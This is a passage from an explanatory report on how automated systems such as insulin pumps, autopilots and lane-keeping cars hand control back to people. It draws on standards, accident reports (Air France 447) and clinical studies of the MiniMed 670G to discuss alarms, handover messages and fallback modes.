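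An alarm can also be correct but useless. The IEC counts an alarm as "nonactionable" if the person already knows about the problem. For example, a pump alarm that keeps sounding while the nurse is at the bedside looking for the cause is nonactionable, and it makes the nurse's job harder.

*A Safe and Interoperable Distributed Alarm Notification System* (2017) found that false alarm rates had not fallen in practice, despite many convincing technical proposals. It attributes this to a "better-safe-than-sorry" attitude among manufacturers and approval authorities, who accept many false alarms rather than risk missing a real one. This may be reasonable for each device on its own, but nurses have to listen to the alarms from all of them.

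Prioritising alarms can greatly reduce noise. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, 2014) describes a hospital unit that widened its limits for heart rate alarms and made the remaining ones high priority, so that a nurse had to respond to each. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967. This is strong evidence that a unit can silence most of its alarms, but weaker evidence that doing so is safe, because a before-and-after study of one unit would probably not reveal a rare missed emergency.

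IEC's priority levels are useful for takeover requests because they describe how an alarm should affect a nurse's work. A high-priority alarm should interrupt the work immediately, a medium-priority one should make the nurse rearrange current tasks, and a low-priority one should affect only later plans. In the two-stage request described earlier, the first signal could be low priority and the second medium or high, depending on how fast the patient is getting worse. IEC also defines advisories, such as a reminder to take the next blood sample, but the first signal should not be one because advisories are not meant to control risk.

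Escalation increases the number of alerts staff receive. If 30 of every 100 requests go to a second nurse because the first hasn't answered in time, staff receive 130 alerts. A longer wait before escalating would reduce that number but leave some patients without help for longer. NVKF suggests reviewing these delays periodically, using dashboards that show how many alarms each department receives.

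### What the message must contain

IEC requires every device that sounds an alarm to identify the equipment the alarm came from. The alarm should also convey its urgency, the general type of cause, and the patient or location. This information is enough for a nurse to find the right bed.

FDA's guidance covers what the nurse needs on arrival. Its example is a drug delivery device that leaves automatic mode because a sensor has disconnected. The device should tell the user:

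- the reason for the change
- how much drug it delivered in automatic mode
- the history of vital signs
- how to resolve the problem

Reporting the amount of drug is essential for insulin, because a nurse who doesn't know how much is still acting may give too much. FDA also recommends that, before the device resumes automatic control, it prompt the user to report what treatment they gave in the meantime, so that it can stay within its safety limits.

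The last item on the list is easy when a sensor has disconnected, because someone only needs to reconnect it, but difficult when the insulin has stopped working for an unknown reason. Because of automation bias, it would be safer for the pump to report that the cause is unknown and list what to check than to display a guess.

Lynn (2019), in *Artificial intelligence systems for complex decision-making in acute care medicine*, argues that an AI system handing care to a doctor should meet at least the standard for a handover between two doctors. Lynn's example is a system that reports only that it has detected sepsis, with a severity score of 20. This report would count as a communication error if it came from a human expert, because it leaves out how the measurements changed over time and which are getting worse quickly. This is Lynn's opinion, not an experimental finding, but clinicians have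 tested standards for their own handovers.

### I-PASS

One widely used standard is I-PASS, named for the initials of its five elements. FDA's list has several gaps by comparison.

| I-PASS element | What it covers | Matching items in FDA's list |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | None |
| Patient summary | What has happened and the current treatment | Reason, drug given, history of vital signs |
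| Action list | What needs doing | How to resolve the problem |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might happen next and what to do then | None |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver repeats the main points | None |

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the US and Canada. They recorded errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and then recorded errors for another six, at the same time of year as the first period. Research nurses searched medical records and staff reports for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

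| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm from preventable errors | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from treatment without any error | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Handovers took 2.4 minutes per patient before and 2.5 minutes afterwards. There was little change in harm that better communication could not have prevented, which suggests that the patients had not simply become easier to treat.

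The study had no comparison hospitals, however, and the nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were in. Written and spoken handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. One hospital had an especially large drop, from 54.0 to 29.8 errors per 100 admissions. Without that hospital, the overall reduction would be about 17%.

For an infusion pump, the most discouraging result is that medication errors fell only slightly, and the fall was not statistically significant. Besides the list of headings, the programme included a two-hour workshop and role play for junior doctors, and senior doctors watched their handovers and gave feedback. Starmer and colleagues cannot tell which parts were essential. A pump that arranges its message under the I-PASS headings would copy the easiest part of the programme, and nobody knows whether that part works by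 itself.

Later studies confirm that I-PASS improves handovers but provide less evidence that patients benefit. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) analysed 705 electronic handovers. Eight of the nine elements measured were still better after 18 months, but readmission rates had not changed significantly. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* notes that the long-term use of I-PASS by more experienced doctors, and in other settings, needs further consideration. This is relevant to pumps because the staff who respond to them will often be experienced, and few will be junior doctors on a children's ward.

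### When the sender is a machine

A pump could display the first four elements of I-PASS, but the fifth is a conversation in which the receiver repeats the plan, so the sender can notice a mistake or a hesitation and explain again. For example, if a nurse taking over from a colleague said that the next step was to raise the insulin, the colleague would realise that the nurse had missed that the dose was already at its limit.

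A pump can do part of this by prompting the nurse to enter the current dose before changing it, then comparing the entry with its own record. This would catch a nurse who had misread the number or gone to the wrong pump, but not one who copied the number correctly without understanding why the dose was so high.

A system could do more by answering questions. Sujan and colleagues suggest treating an explanation as a dialogue, in which the user can question the AI's decisions. A nurse could ask when the dose reached its maximum, or what assumptions about meals the pump had used. But people who have misunderstood a situation often don't know what to ask, whereas a colleague might notice that they looked puzzled. The answers would also be limited to the system's own data, which would not include the unrecorded steroid.

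For this reason, it may be better to treat the pump's message as the start of a handover between people. The nurse who responds will often need to call a doctor, and that call can include the questions and repetition that the pump's message lacks. The message should therefore be easy to read out over the phone.

In *Designing Interactions in Automated Vehicles*, Clark (2020) reviewed handover methods from high-risk shift work, including standard protocols, two-way conversation, use of past information and preparation before the handover, and applied such methods to cars. One simulator study recreated communication between people in a vehicle. It examined open questions and measured workload and changes in speed and sideways movement after the handover. Another examined how spoken cues affected where drivers looked. Clark also ran workshops in which learner, intermediate and advanced drivers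 worked on handover designs. Clark then built and tested an automated assistant.

Clark concludes that the driver and the assistant should pass messages to each other as "co-drivers", which can raise situation awareness and help drivers trust the car appropriately. The research supports making handover a two-way exchange when there is time, but it is weaker evidence for doing so at the bedside. A driver can compare the assistant's report with the road ahead, and a steady course after the handover is a reasonable sign of success. A nurse cannot see a patient's blood sugar and may not know for an hour whether the new dose was right.

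The workshops also raise the question of whether experienced and inexperienced hospital staff should get the same message. FDA recommends considering users' previous knowledge of similar devices. A pump could give new nurses more explanation, as long as every nurse still received the same facts about the patient.

### A sample message

Suppose the insulin pump sends a takeover request at 14:00 for the patient whose blood sugar is 25 at the maximum dose. The first column of this table, read from top to bottom, is a possible message. The other columns give the level of situation awareness each item supports and how it supports it. The figures are invented.

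| Message | Level | What it does for the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Bed 7, insulin pump | Perception | Identifies the patient and the device |
| Blood sugar 25, up from 19 at 12:00 | Perception | Gives the current value and its direction |
| Insulin at maximum, 4 ml/h, since 13:45. 5.25 ml given since 12:00 | Perception | Shows what the pump has already tried |
| Pump still running at 4 ml/h | Perception | Prevents the mistake of thinking it has stopped |
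| Sugar still rising on full dose. Cause unknown | Understanding | Explains the request without guessing at a diagnosis |
| Check the line and any new drugs, including steroids | Understanding | Directs the search for a cause |
| Forecast 27 by 15:00 if nothing changes | Anticipation | Shows what will happen without treatment |
| Take over by 14:20. More than 4 ml/h needs a doctor's order | Anticipation | Gives the time available and warns of a likely delay |

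The message covers all four items on FDA's list, although it gives only two readings as history. The deadline partly serves the purpose of illness severity in I-PASS, and the note about the doctor's order helps the nurse plan ahead. The forecast is the least reliable item because it doesn't account for the effect of any unrecorded steroid, so the nurse should ask about new drugs before relying on it.

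### Completeness and speed

The sample message has about 65 words and takes roughly 20 seconds to read. Another 100 words of history would add half a minute. For the patient whose glucose is falling by 0.05 mmol/L a minute, that delay would mean a further drop of 0.025 mmol/L, which is too little to matter. In the earlier anaesthetic emergency, only 25 seconds were left, so the same delay would harm the patient. The right length therefore depends on the time available, and a device that can estimate this could shorten its message when time is short.

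The pump can also divide the message between places. A nurse down the corridor needs the bed, the problem and the deadline in order to decide whether to leave the current task. The drug total and the checks can wait until the nurse reaches the pump, and a graph of the whole shift can be one touch away. NVKF strongly advises that alarms be readable on a phone without any action from the user, and that the recent history of alarms be accessible there. (An AI agent that has managed someone's care for weeks has a much longer history to convey, and a graph will not be enough.)

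If a message is split across two screens, nobody may open the second. Anything that would change the nurse's first action therefore belongs on the first screen at the bedside. For a patient with low blood sugar, that includes the amount of insulin still active in the body, because one dose of glucose may not be enough. An anaesthetist who has been with the patient throughout already knows most of the history and may need only the reason for the alarm and the first thing to check.

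## What the machine does while control passes

The person needs time to read even a short message and look at the patient, and the machine has to do something in the meantime. There are four main designs for this, and many systems combine them.

| Design | What the machine does | If nobody takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt disconnection | Stops controlling at once | Nobody is in control |
| Continued operation | Keeps control until a person accepts it | It carries on until it can no longer cope |
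| Gradual or shared transfer | Reduces its part as the person does more | Control weakens, unless the machine takes its part back |
| Safe state | Moves to a condition chosen in advance, such as a stationary car | It stays there for as long as that remains safe |

### Air France 447

When automation disconnects abruptly, the person has no time to prepare before taking control. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was cruising at about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, uses the flight recorders to reconstruct what happened next.

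| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust. The copilot in the right seat takes the controls |
| 2 seconds | The aircraft has rolled 8.4 degrees without any input from the pilots |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot calls out that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left speed display is correct again. The aircraft has climbed and lost about 50 knots |
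| 46 seconds | A stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

In the accident, which killed everyone on board, ice crystals had probably blocked the aircraft's Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The copilot pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds and kept making nose-up inputs for much of the next minute.

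The recorder data show these control inputs, the warnings and the aircraft's path, but not why the copilot kept pulling up. BEA does not choose between several possible explanations, including that he was absorbed in stopping the roll, had wanted to climb before the disconnection, or was too overloaded to make sense of the situation. The recorders did not store the speed on his right-hand display, so part of what he saw is a reconstruction. BEA also could not determine whether either copilot recognised the stall warning.

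The cockpit equipment made the problem harder to diagnose. A loud alarm signalled that the autopilot had disconnected, but no message identified unreliable airspeed as the reason. Another alert then sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. In similar incidents that BEA studied, nearly all the crews who heard a stall warning also thought it irrelevant, and BEA considered the surprise of the first few seconds normal for any crew. *The Final Chapter*, an article on the report in the magazine Flying, is therefore too narrow in attributing almost all of the events to crew training and expectations.

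The accident fits the view that automation had left the pilots out of the loop, since they went from a quiet cruise to manual flight in an instant, at an altitude where they had little practice at flying by hand. It does not prove that view, because one accident cannot show how the same pilots would have coped with false speeds if they had been flying manually all along.

The autopilot could not have continued as before, because it had lost a measurement it depended on. It might still have been able to hold the aircraft's attitude and a suitable thrust for a short time. The left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, so even half a minute of this support could have been valuable. Similarly, a medical device that loses its sensor can either hand over control or continue with less information.

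### Regulation 157

The UN rule for automated lane keeping combines continued operation with a safe state. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that control their own speed and steering within a lane, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The original rule, in force since January 2021, had a limit of 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised this to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. The transfer works as follows:

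1. The car issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks, it does this as soon as it detects the problem.
2. It keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may not normally stop. If the driver was watching a film on the car's own screen, the screen switches off.
3. It escalates the demand within four seconds.
4. It gives up control if the driver takes hold of the wheel and is attentive, which it judges from the direction of the driver's eyes or head. A driver holding the wheel can also override the system by steering, braking or accelerating.
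5. If the driver does not respond, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. It switches on the hazard lights and brings the car to a stop.

For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to complete the whole sequence and stop before it gets there. The regulation sets a normal braking limit of 4 metres per second squared during the manoeuvre. If the car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at that limit, it needs these distances:

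| Speed | Travelled in 10 seconds | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 202 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, but the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study took more than 20 seconds. That driver's car could have begun to stop before the driver took over. After a severe failure, the car may also start the manoeuvre at once instead of waiting ten seconds.

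A car that makes a "minimum risk" stop on a motorway is still in some danger. The system must look for the best stopping place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder, but if it cannot change lanes, it stops in its current lane.

Two parts of the regulation would transfer well to an infusion pump. The first is that a driver with hands on the wheel must also be attentive before the car gives up control. By the same reasoning, a pump should keep dosing until the nurse is at the bed and has confirmed the rate, even if the nurse has already accepted an alert on a phone. The second is that the car checks that the driver is available before it needs to hand over control. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and then a transition demand if 15 seconds pass without a suitable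 response. A pump could similarly check after each shift change that someone has accepted responsibility for it.

A machine should keep operating while control passes only if the treatment it is giving still helps the patient. If the insulin pump is at its limit of four millilitres an hour and blood sugar is still high, continuing at that rate is better than giving no insulin while the doctor is on the way. But the pump should stop insulin before anyone arrives if blood sugar is falling.

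### Newer rules for cars without a driver

In June 2026 the UN forum responsible for vehicle rules adopted its first global regulations for fully automated driving, which do not cover systems that only assist a driver. An official of the forum's working party expected the regulations to take effect in January 2027 (Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle legislation, lists the main text as UN Regulation No. 185.

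According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the automated system must drive at least as well as a competent person. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so they would still apply to automated vehicles, including those with no steering wheel or pedals. A vehicle without these controls has no driver to receive a transition demand, so its safety depends much more on what it can do alone. A draft amendment from May, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with a phrase about fallback to a "mitigated risk condition". The new wording describes the state the vehicle ends up in, which matters more than the manoeuvre when nobody will take over.

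Regulation 157 is still changing too. The Council of the EU listed it among the regulations that the forum might modify in June 2026, and in September Britain and Germany proposed changes to its requirements for manufacturers' safety management.

Medicine cannot fully adopt the approach used in automated driving. A car that has stopped can usually stay where it is until help arrives, but a patient who depends on a drug may get worse whether the pump stops or keeps running. Hospitals will therefore need someone to take over even from very capable devices.

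### Gradual and shared transfer

A machine can reduce its support gradually instead of giving up control in one step. Under Regulation 157, a car may keep correcting the steering after the driver takes over, gradually reducing its help so that the driver gets used to the task. But the car must not switch by itself to another function that keeps steering or controlling speed. This prevents drivers from thinking that they have taken over while the car is still partly driving, or that the car is driving when it isn't.

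The same idea is harder to apply to a drug. Suppose a device delivers the average of its own rate and the nurse's. The device calculates 6 ml/h and the nurse sets 10, so the patient gets 8, which matches neither. If the nurse raises the setting to 12 and the patient's blood pressure rises above the device's target, the device may cut its rate to 4. The patient still gets 8. The nurse could easily conclude that the drug has stopped working, when in fact the device is cancelling each change.

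People have this difficulty with each other as well. On Air France 447, neither pilot could easily see what the other was doing with his control stick. At one point the copilot in the left seat took control without announcing it, and his colleague silently took it back almost immediately. The recorders later showed both making inputs at the same time. Anyone sharing control with a machine must be able to see its inputs, and there must be a clear rule about whose input counts.

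Dividing the work by function avoids most of these problems. The nurse sets the rate, and the device keeps only a few protective tasks, such as refusing a dose above a hard limit or stopping insulin when glucose is low. Under Regulation 157, emergency braking and stability control similarly stay on after the lane-keeping system switches off. For an infusion, this kind of continuing support seems better than a blended dose because the nurse always knows what rate the patient should be getting.

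### Bumpless transfer

Whichever design is used, the dose should not jump just because control has passed between the machine and the operator. Control engineers call a switch without a jump "bumpless transfer". When a system goes from automatic to manual, this means starting the manual setting at the last automatic output. Suppose a pump is delivering 8 ml/h of a drug that raises blood pressure, and the manual setting has been at 3 ml/h since the morning. If the manual setting is not updated to match, pressing the manual button cuts the dose by more than half. Bumpless transfer keeps the pump at 8 ml/h until the nurse changes it.

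Going back to automatic is slightly more complicated, because many controllers carry a memory of past errors. Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, describe a common type that they used to set drug infusions in pigs. Its output is the sum of three terms:

output = proportional term + integral term + derivative term

The proportional term depends on the current gap between the measured pressure and the target. The integral term adds up the gap over time, so it keeps growing while the pressure stays too low. This lets the controller give more to a patient who responds weakly. The derivative term depends on how fast the gap is changing and helps prevent overshoot.

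In an invented example, the pressure is 5 below target. The proportional term contributes 1 ml/h and the integral term 7, for a total of 8. The derivative term is zero throughout. The nurse takes over and raises the rate to 10, and the pressure reaches its target after 20 minutes. The gap is now zero, so when the nurse switches back to automatic, the whole dose comes from the integral term.

| What happened to the integral term during manual control | Dose on return to automatic |
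|---|---|
| It stayed frozen at 7 | 7 ml/h, a sudden drop of 3 |
| It kept growing, by 5 | 12 ml/h, a sudden rise of 2 |
| The controller reset it to match the manual rate | 10 ml/h, no change |

For a bumpless return, the controller sets the integral term to the manual rate minus the other two terms.

Matching protects the patient from the switch, but it also preserves any mistake in the last automatic dose. In the earlier example of internal bleeding, the device had raised the dose from 2 units to 6 after 20 minutes, and the monitor still showed a pressure of 66. Suppose a second patient isn't bleeding but has a sensor whose readings drift down by 6 every ten minutes. The device responds the same way, and its log is identical. If the device then detects a fault and has to give up automatic control, the true pressures would be as follows once the dose has taken full effect.

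| What the device does at minute 20 | Bleeding patient | Stable patient, faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the last dose of 6 units | 66 | 78 |
| Returns to the starting dose of 2 units | 54 | 66 |
| Stops | 48 | 60 |

Holding the last dose is best for the first patient, whose pressure will keep falling with further bleeding, and worst for the second. The two patients look the same in the device's records, but a separate reading from an arm cuff could tell them apart in about a minute. It makes sense to hold the dose briefly and put that reading first on the nurse's list.

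The last output can also be wrong when no sensor has misled the controller, because it may have been a temporary correction. Shortly before the disconnection on Air France 447, the crew had asked for a lower speed, so the automatic system had reduced the thrust. When the system disconnected, the thrust locked at 84% on the scale that pilots use, although level flight needed 95%. The copilot restored it 13 seconds later. The steep climb probably reduced the speed much more, but BEA says the low thrust contributed. An insulin pump that fails during a short burst of extra insulin could make the same error, with more serious effects, if it continues the burst. Matching the output to its average over the last stable period would avoid that.

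### Fallback modes in medical devices

IEC 60601-1-10 is the international standard for developing the controllers of closed-loop medical devices. FDA recommends that manufacturers follow this standard and takes its definition of a fallback mode from it. FDA adds that a device in fallback mode should not impede a user who is trying to take over.

The device's three basic fallbacks are to stop treatment, continue at a preset dose, or switch to manual control. In FDA's example of a disconnected sensor, the device switches to open-loop delivery, which gives a preset dose without measuring the patient's response.

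Moving to manual control protects the patient only if somebody is there to take over, and even then that person may need a while to find the right dose. Sriram and colleagues cite research in which intensive care nurses followed detailed instructions for adjusting norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and took a median of 32 minutes to reach the target. A device that hands over control therefore needs a sensible starting dose and has to keep giving it until the nurse changes it.

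The choice between stopping and holding depends on what the drug does and on how the patient would manage without it.

| Treatment and patient | Main danger of stopping | Main danger of holding a preset dose | Usually safer at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine for septic shock | Pressure collapses within minutes | Pressure drifts too high or too low | Hold |
| Sedative, patient breathing unaided | Patient wakes or becomes distressed | Breathing becomes too weak | Stop |
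| Sedative, patient paralysed for surgery and on a ventilator | Patient wakes but cannot move | Blood pressure falls | Hold |
| Insulin, low blood sugar | Blood sugar rises later | Blood sugar falls further | Stop |
| Insulin, type 1 diabetes and steady blood sugar | Acids build up in the blood over hours | Blood sugar falls if the patient misses a meal | Hold a low dose |

The two sedated patients could be receiving the same drug from the same model of pump. For the one who is breathing unaided, some discomfort is acceptable if it avoids a dose that might stop their breathing. The paralysed patient is on a ventilator, so waking during surgery is the more urgent danger. If the manufacturer set one fallback for the drug, it would be wrong for one of these patients. The clinician could instead choose the fallback when starting the infusion, and the device could prompt them to choose again if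 the patient's circumstances change, for example when the patient comes off the ventilator.

Drugs that lower blood pressure are especially difficult. Sriram and colleagues summarise guidelines that aim for a systolic pressure (the upper of the two numbers in a reading) of 140 to 150 after bleeding in the brain, and warn against going below 140. Holding the dose is unlikely to keep a patient within that ten-point range for long, and stopping the drug may let the pressure climb straight out of it. Neither fallback is safe for long, so the device needs to call someone urgently. For a patient with a tear in the wall of the aorta, the aim is a systolic pressure below 120 within 20 minutes. A rise is the greater worry for this patient, so holding the dose is easier to justify.

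What the machine can do also depends on the type of fault. A pump can hold a dose after losing its sensor, but not if its line is blocked or its motor is broken. If only the sensor has failed, a backup sensor may make a fallback unnecessary. FDA mentions both possibilities and also recommends that the device verify that its therapy stays within limits. For instance, a device that controls oxygen should never deliver a mixture with less than 21% oxygen, the proportion in ordinary air.

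Every preset dose is safe for only a limited time, because it was chosen to suit the patient's condition at the moment of the fault. If the sensor fails while the bleeding patient is on 6 units, holding that dose keeps the pressure at 66 at first, but the pressure will fall to 60 ten minutes later. The usual alarm at 60 will not sound, because it depends on the failed sensor. A device that holds a dose should therefore show an estimate of how long the dose will remain safe, and alert staff well before that time runs out.

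### Returning to automatic mode

Designers must decide whether a device may restart by itself once the fault is gone. Under Regulation 157, a driver cannot reactivate the driving system after a minimum risk manoeuvre until they have restarted the engine. After an ordinary takeover, the driver must deliberately reactivate the system, and it becomes active only if its checks show that the driver, the car and the road are all suitable.

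Air France 447 shows the risk of automation returning less noticeably. The flight directors, bars on the display that guide the pilot's inputs, disappeared after the disconnection and later came back without anyone selecting them. They were now in a different mode, which guided the pilots towards a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Neither copilot mentioned the change. BEA inferred from the flying copilot's inputs that the bars had probably influenced him. The automation was not controlling the aircraft, but its guidance may have helped to keep the nose up.

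If a hospital device needs human confirmation to resume automatic control, a glucose sensor that loses contact for 30 seconds at night might leave the patient on a fixed dose for an hour because no nurse is free to press a button. One reasonable compromise is to let the device resume after a brief interruption if nobody has changed the treatment, and to require confirmation in all other cases. The display should show clearly which mode is active, and the device should record every switch between modes, as FDA recommends.

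An insulin example shows why FDA wants the device to prompt for any manual treatment before it resumes. Suppose each unit of insulin eventually lowers a patient's blood sugar by 1 mmol/L, the level is 14 and the target is 8. The nurse has just injected 4 units, which have not begun to work. If the nurse enters them, the pump gives another 2 and the level falls to 8. If the nurse doesn't, the pump gives 6, and the total of 10 units lowers the level to 4, the lower limit in the earlier examples.

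The pump's log may not show all the insulin a patient received, because staff may have used a syringe or another pump. The nurse should report those doses and anything else that changes the patient's response, such as glucose, a steroid or a new feeding plan. A busy nurse may skip a long form, so the pump could fill in what it delivered and leave only the rest for the nurse to enter. If the nurse doesn't know what a colleague gave, the safest course may be to stay in manual mode until any unrecorded insulin would have worn off.

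A pump that learns from the patient can repeat the mistake in later doses. In the example, 6 units would appear to have lowered blood sugar by 10 mmol/L, so the pump would calculate that each unit lowers it by about 1.7 mmol/L. The next time the level reached 14, it would give 3.6 units instead of 6 and leave the patient at 10.4. The device therefore has to exclude the period of manual treatment from its learning unless it has a complete record of what the patient was given.

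## What closed-loop and robotic medical devices have shown

The doses in that example are invented, but people with type 1 diabetes already use automatic pumps that hand control back to them. Studies of these pumps have counted thousands of times that automatic control ended. Trials of automated anaesthesia and blood pressure control have mostly measured how well the machine treats the patient while it is working, so they provide little evidence about how well a person takes over.

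### How the MiniMed 670G gives up control

The US regulator approved the first commercial closed-loop insulin system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016. It is a hybrid system, so the patient is also the operator. In Auto Mode, the pump controls basal insulin, the background supply the body needs between meals, but the patient still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal.

The German Diabetes Society's technology group wrote *Einschätzung zum Sicherheitssystem im Auto-Modus bei der Insulinpumpe 670G des Herstellers Medtronic* (DDG, 2021) for Germany's medical device regulator. The assessment explains how the 670G pump calculates a dose. Every five minutes, the pump compares the sensor glucose reading with a fixed target of 6.7 mmol/L. It also estimates how far one unit of insulin lowers the user's glucose, based on how much insulin they have used over the past six days. For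 someone who uses 50 units a day, the estimate is 2 mmol/L.

If this person's glucose is 10.7, which is 4 above target, the full correction would be 2 units, minus any insulin still active. If the user has set the insulin's duration to three hours, the pump gives only one thirty-sixth of the correction, about 0.06 units, and recalculates five minutes later. These small steps make a dangerous overdose unlikely, but they also make the pump slow to correct for a meal the user forgot to enter.

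Medtronic's *Safe Basal* lists the conditions in which the pump stops trusting its own control:

- insulin has been at the minimum for two and a half hours
- insulin has been at the maximum for four hours
- the sensor may be reading too low
- a fingerprick reading differs from the sensor by 35% or more
- no sensor data have arrived for more than five minutes

The pump then enters a fallback mode called Safe Basal, in which it delivers insulin at a constant rate without using sensor readings. The user has 90 minutes to fix the problem, usually by entering a blood glucose reading from a finger prick. If the problem remains, the pump switches to Manual Mode and delivers a preset basal rate, as an ordinary pump would. According to Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode*, alarms for high glucose and blocked insulin flow can also end automatic control.

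### When nobody answers

The German regulator was worried because, in this sequence, the pump cuts insulin to the minimum when glucose is low but gives more later if the user does not respond.

| Time at minimum delivery | What the pump does if the user does not respond |
|---|---|
| Up to 2.5 hours | Gives very little insulin, or none |
| 2.5 hours | Sounds an alarm and requests a fingerprick reading |
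| 2.5 to 4 hours | Gives a small constant dose, whatever the sensor reads |
| After 4 hours | Gives the full preset basal rate |

The regulator asked whether it was appropriate to restart insulin while plausible sensor readings were still low. DDG defended the design, arguing that when a pump stays at the minimum this long, the sensor is usually reading too low and is often near the end of its life. The person may then have normal or high glucose and be getting almost no insulin, which can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. It said a very small dose guards against this and would not make a real low much worse. DDG knew of no case in which Safe Basal had done so. One of the letter's five signatories used to work for Medtronic.

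This is a convincing defence of the 90 minutes in Safe Basal, but the letter's case for the full dose that follows is much weaker. It says four hours without a response is unlikely as long as the patient is able to act, but the main concern is patients who can't act because they are deeply asleep or unconscious.

In an invented example, the person above has exercised all day and needs only 0.4 units an hour that night, but the preset rate is 1.0. Each hour in Manual Mode delivers 0.6 units too many, enough to lower glucose by 1.2 mmol/L once they have acted. Glucose would fall from 4.4 to 3.2, well below DDG's threshold of 3.9 for low blood sugar. If the sensor is wrong and the true level is 9, the person needs that same dose. The pump cannot distinguish these two cases, just as the blood pressure device could not distinguish a bleeding patient from a faulty sensor, and only a fingerprick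 can show which is true.

DDG is right that the alternatives are worse in one respect. An ordinary pump without a sensor would have delivered insulin at the full rate all night, and long-acting insulin cannot be stopped once it is injected.

### How often it happened

In *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues (2019) followed 105 children aged 7 to 13 who used the pump at home for about three months. Automatic mode ended an average of 5.8 times a week per child, or roughly 8,000 times over the whole trial, mostly because of prolonged high glucose, a failed sensor check or a missed calibration. No child had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis during the months of home use, and the share of time in the target range (3.9 to 10 mmol/L) rose from 56% to 65%.

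That is good evidence that families can usually manage these handovers safely. It is less informative about how they did so, because the trial's outcomes were glucose levels and harms, not the time from an alarm to a parent's response. The trial also had no control group and required an adult to be with the child every night.

*Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart*, a study of people using the 670G, breaks down the reasons more fully. These are the totals for both insulins.

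| Reason automatic mode ended | Exits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose above 16.7 mmol/L for an hour, or above 13.9 for three hours | 359 | 30% |
| Insulin at maximum for 4 hours, then 90 minutes in Safe Basal | 194 | 16% |
| User turned automatic mode off | 171 | 14% |
| Insulin at minimum for 2.5 hours, then 90 minutes in Safe Basal | 144 | 12% |
| User suspended the pump | 9 | 1% |
| Unidentified | 317 | 27% |

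The two rows that end in Safe Basal are the closest these studies come to measuring takeover. In 338 cases, or 28% of the total, the user had 90 minutes to resolve the problem and the pump still ended up in Manual Mode. Drivers in simulators almost always respond within half a minute. Many pump users may have been asleep or in a meeting, and others may have seen the request and decided it could wait. The table leaves out every request that users answered in time, so we can't use it to calculate how often requests fail.

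Practice seems to reduce exits. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, children given structured training on the 670G had 8.4 exits a week in the first two weeks and 4.2 a week in the third month. They may have learned to prevent problems by calibrating on time. But their clinicians had also adjusted the pump's mealtime insulin settings, which alone would reduce exits for high glucose.

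### People who stopped using it

A handover can be safe but still too much trouble for the user. In *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019) followed children and adults starting on the 670G. At three months, 28% had stopped using Auto Mode, and at a year, 33% had.

In some clinics, young people were more likely to stop using the system. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reports that 30% had stopped within six months. In a conference abstract from the same year, Berget reported that 49% had stopped within twelve months. Only 10 of 71 children stopped in *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, but the share of time the group spent in automatic mode fell from 78% after four weeks to 63% after six months.

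Handover is only part of the explanation. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* lists trouble with supplies and insurance, frustration with the technology, and more work than people had expected. But alarms and exits add to that work. In *Real-world, patient-reported and clinic data from individuals with type 1 diabetes* (2021), more than half of users said alarms interrupted their sleep, and 40% disliked the frequent exits. The survey included only the 80 people, of the 132 who had started, who were still using the system after a year, so those who found the alarms intolerable had probably already stopped.

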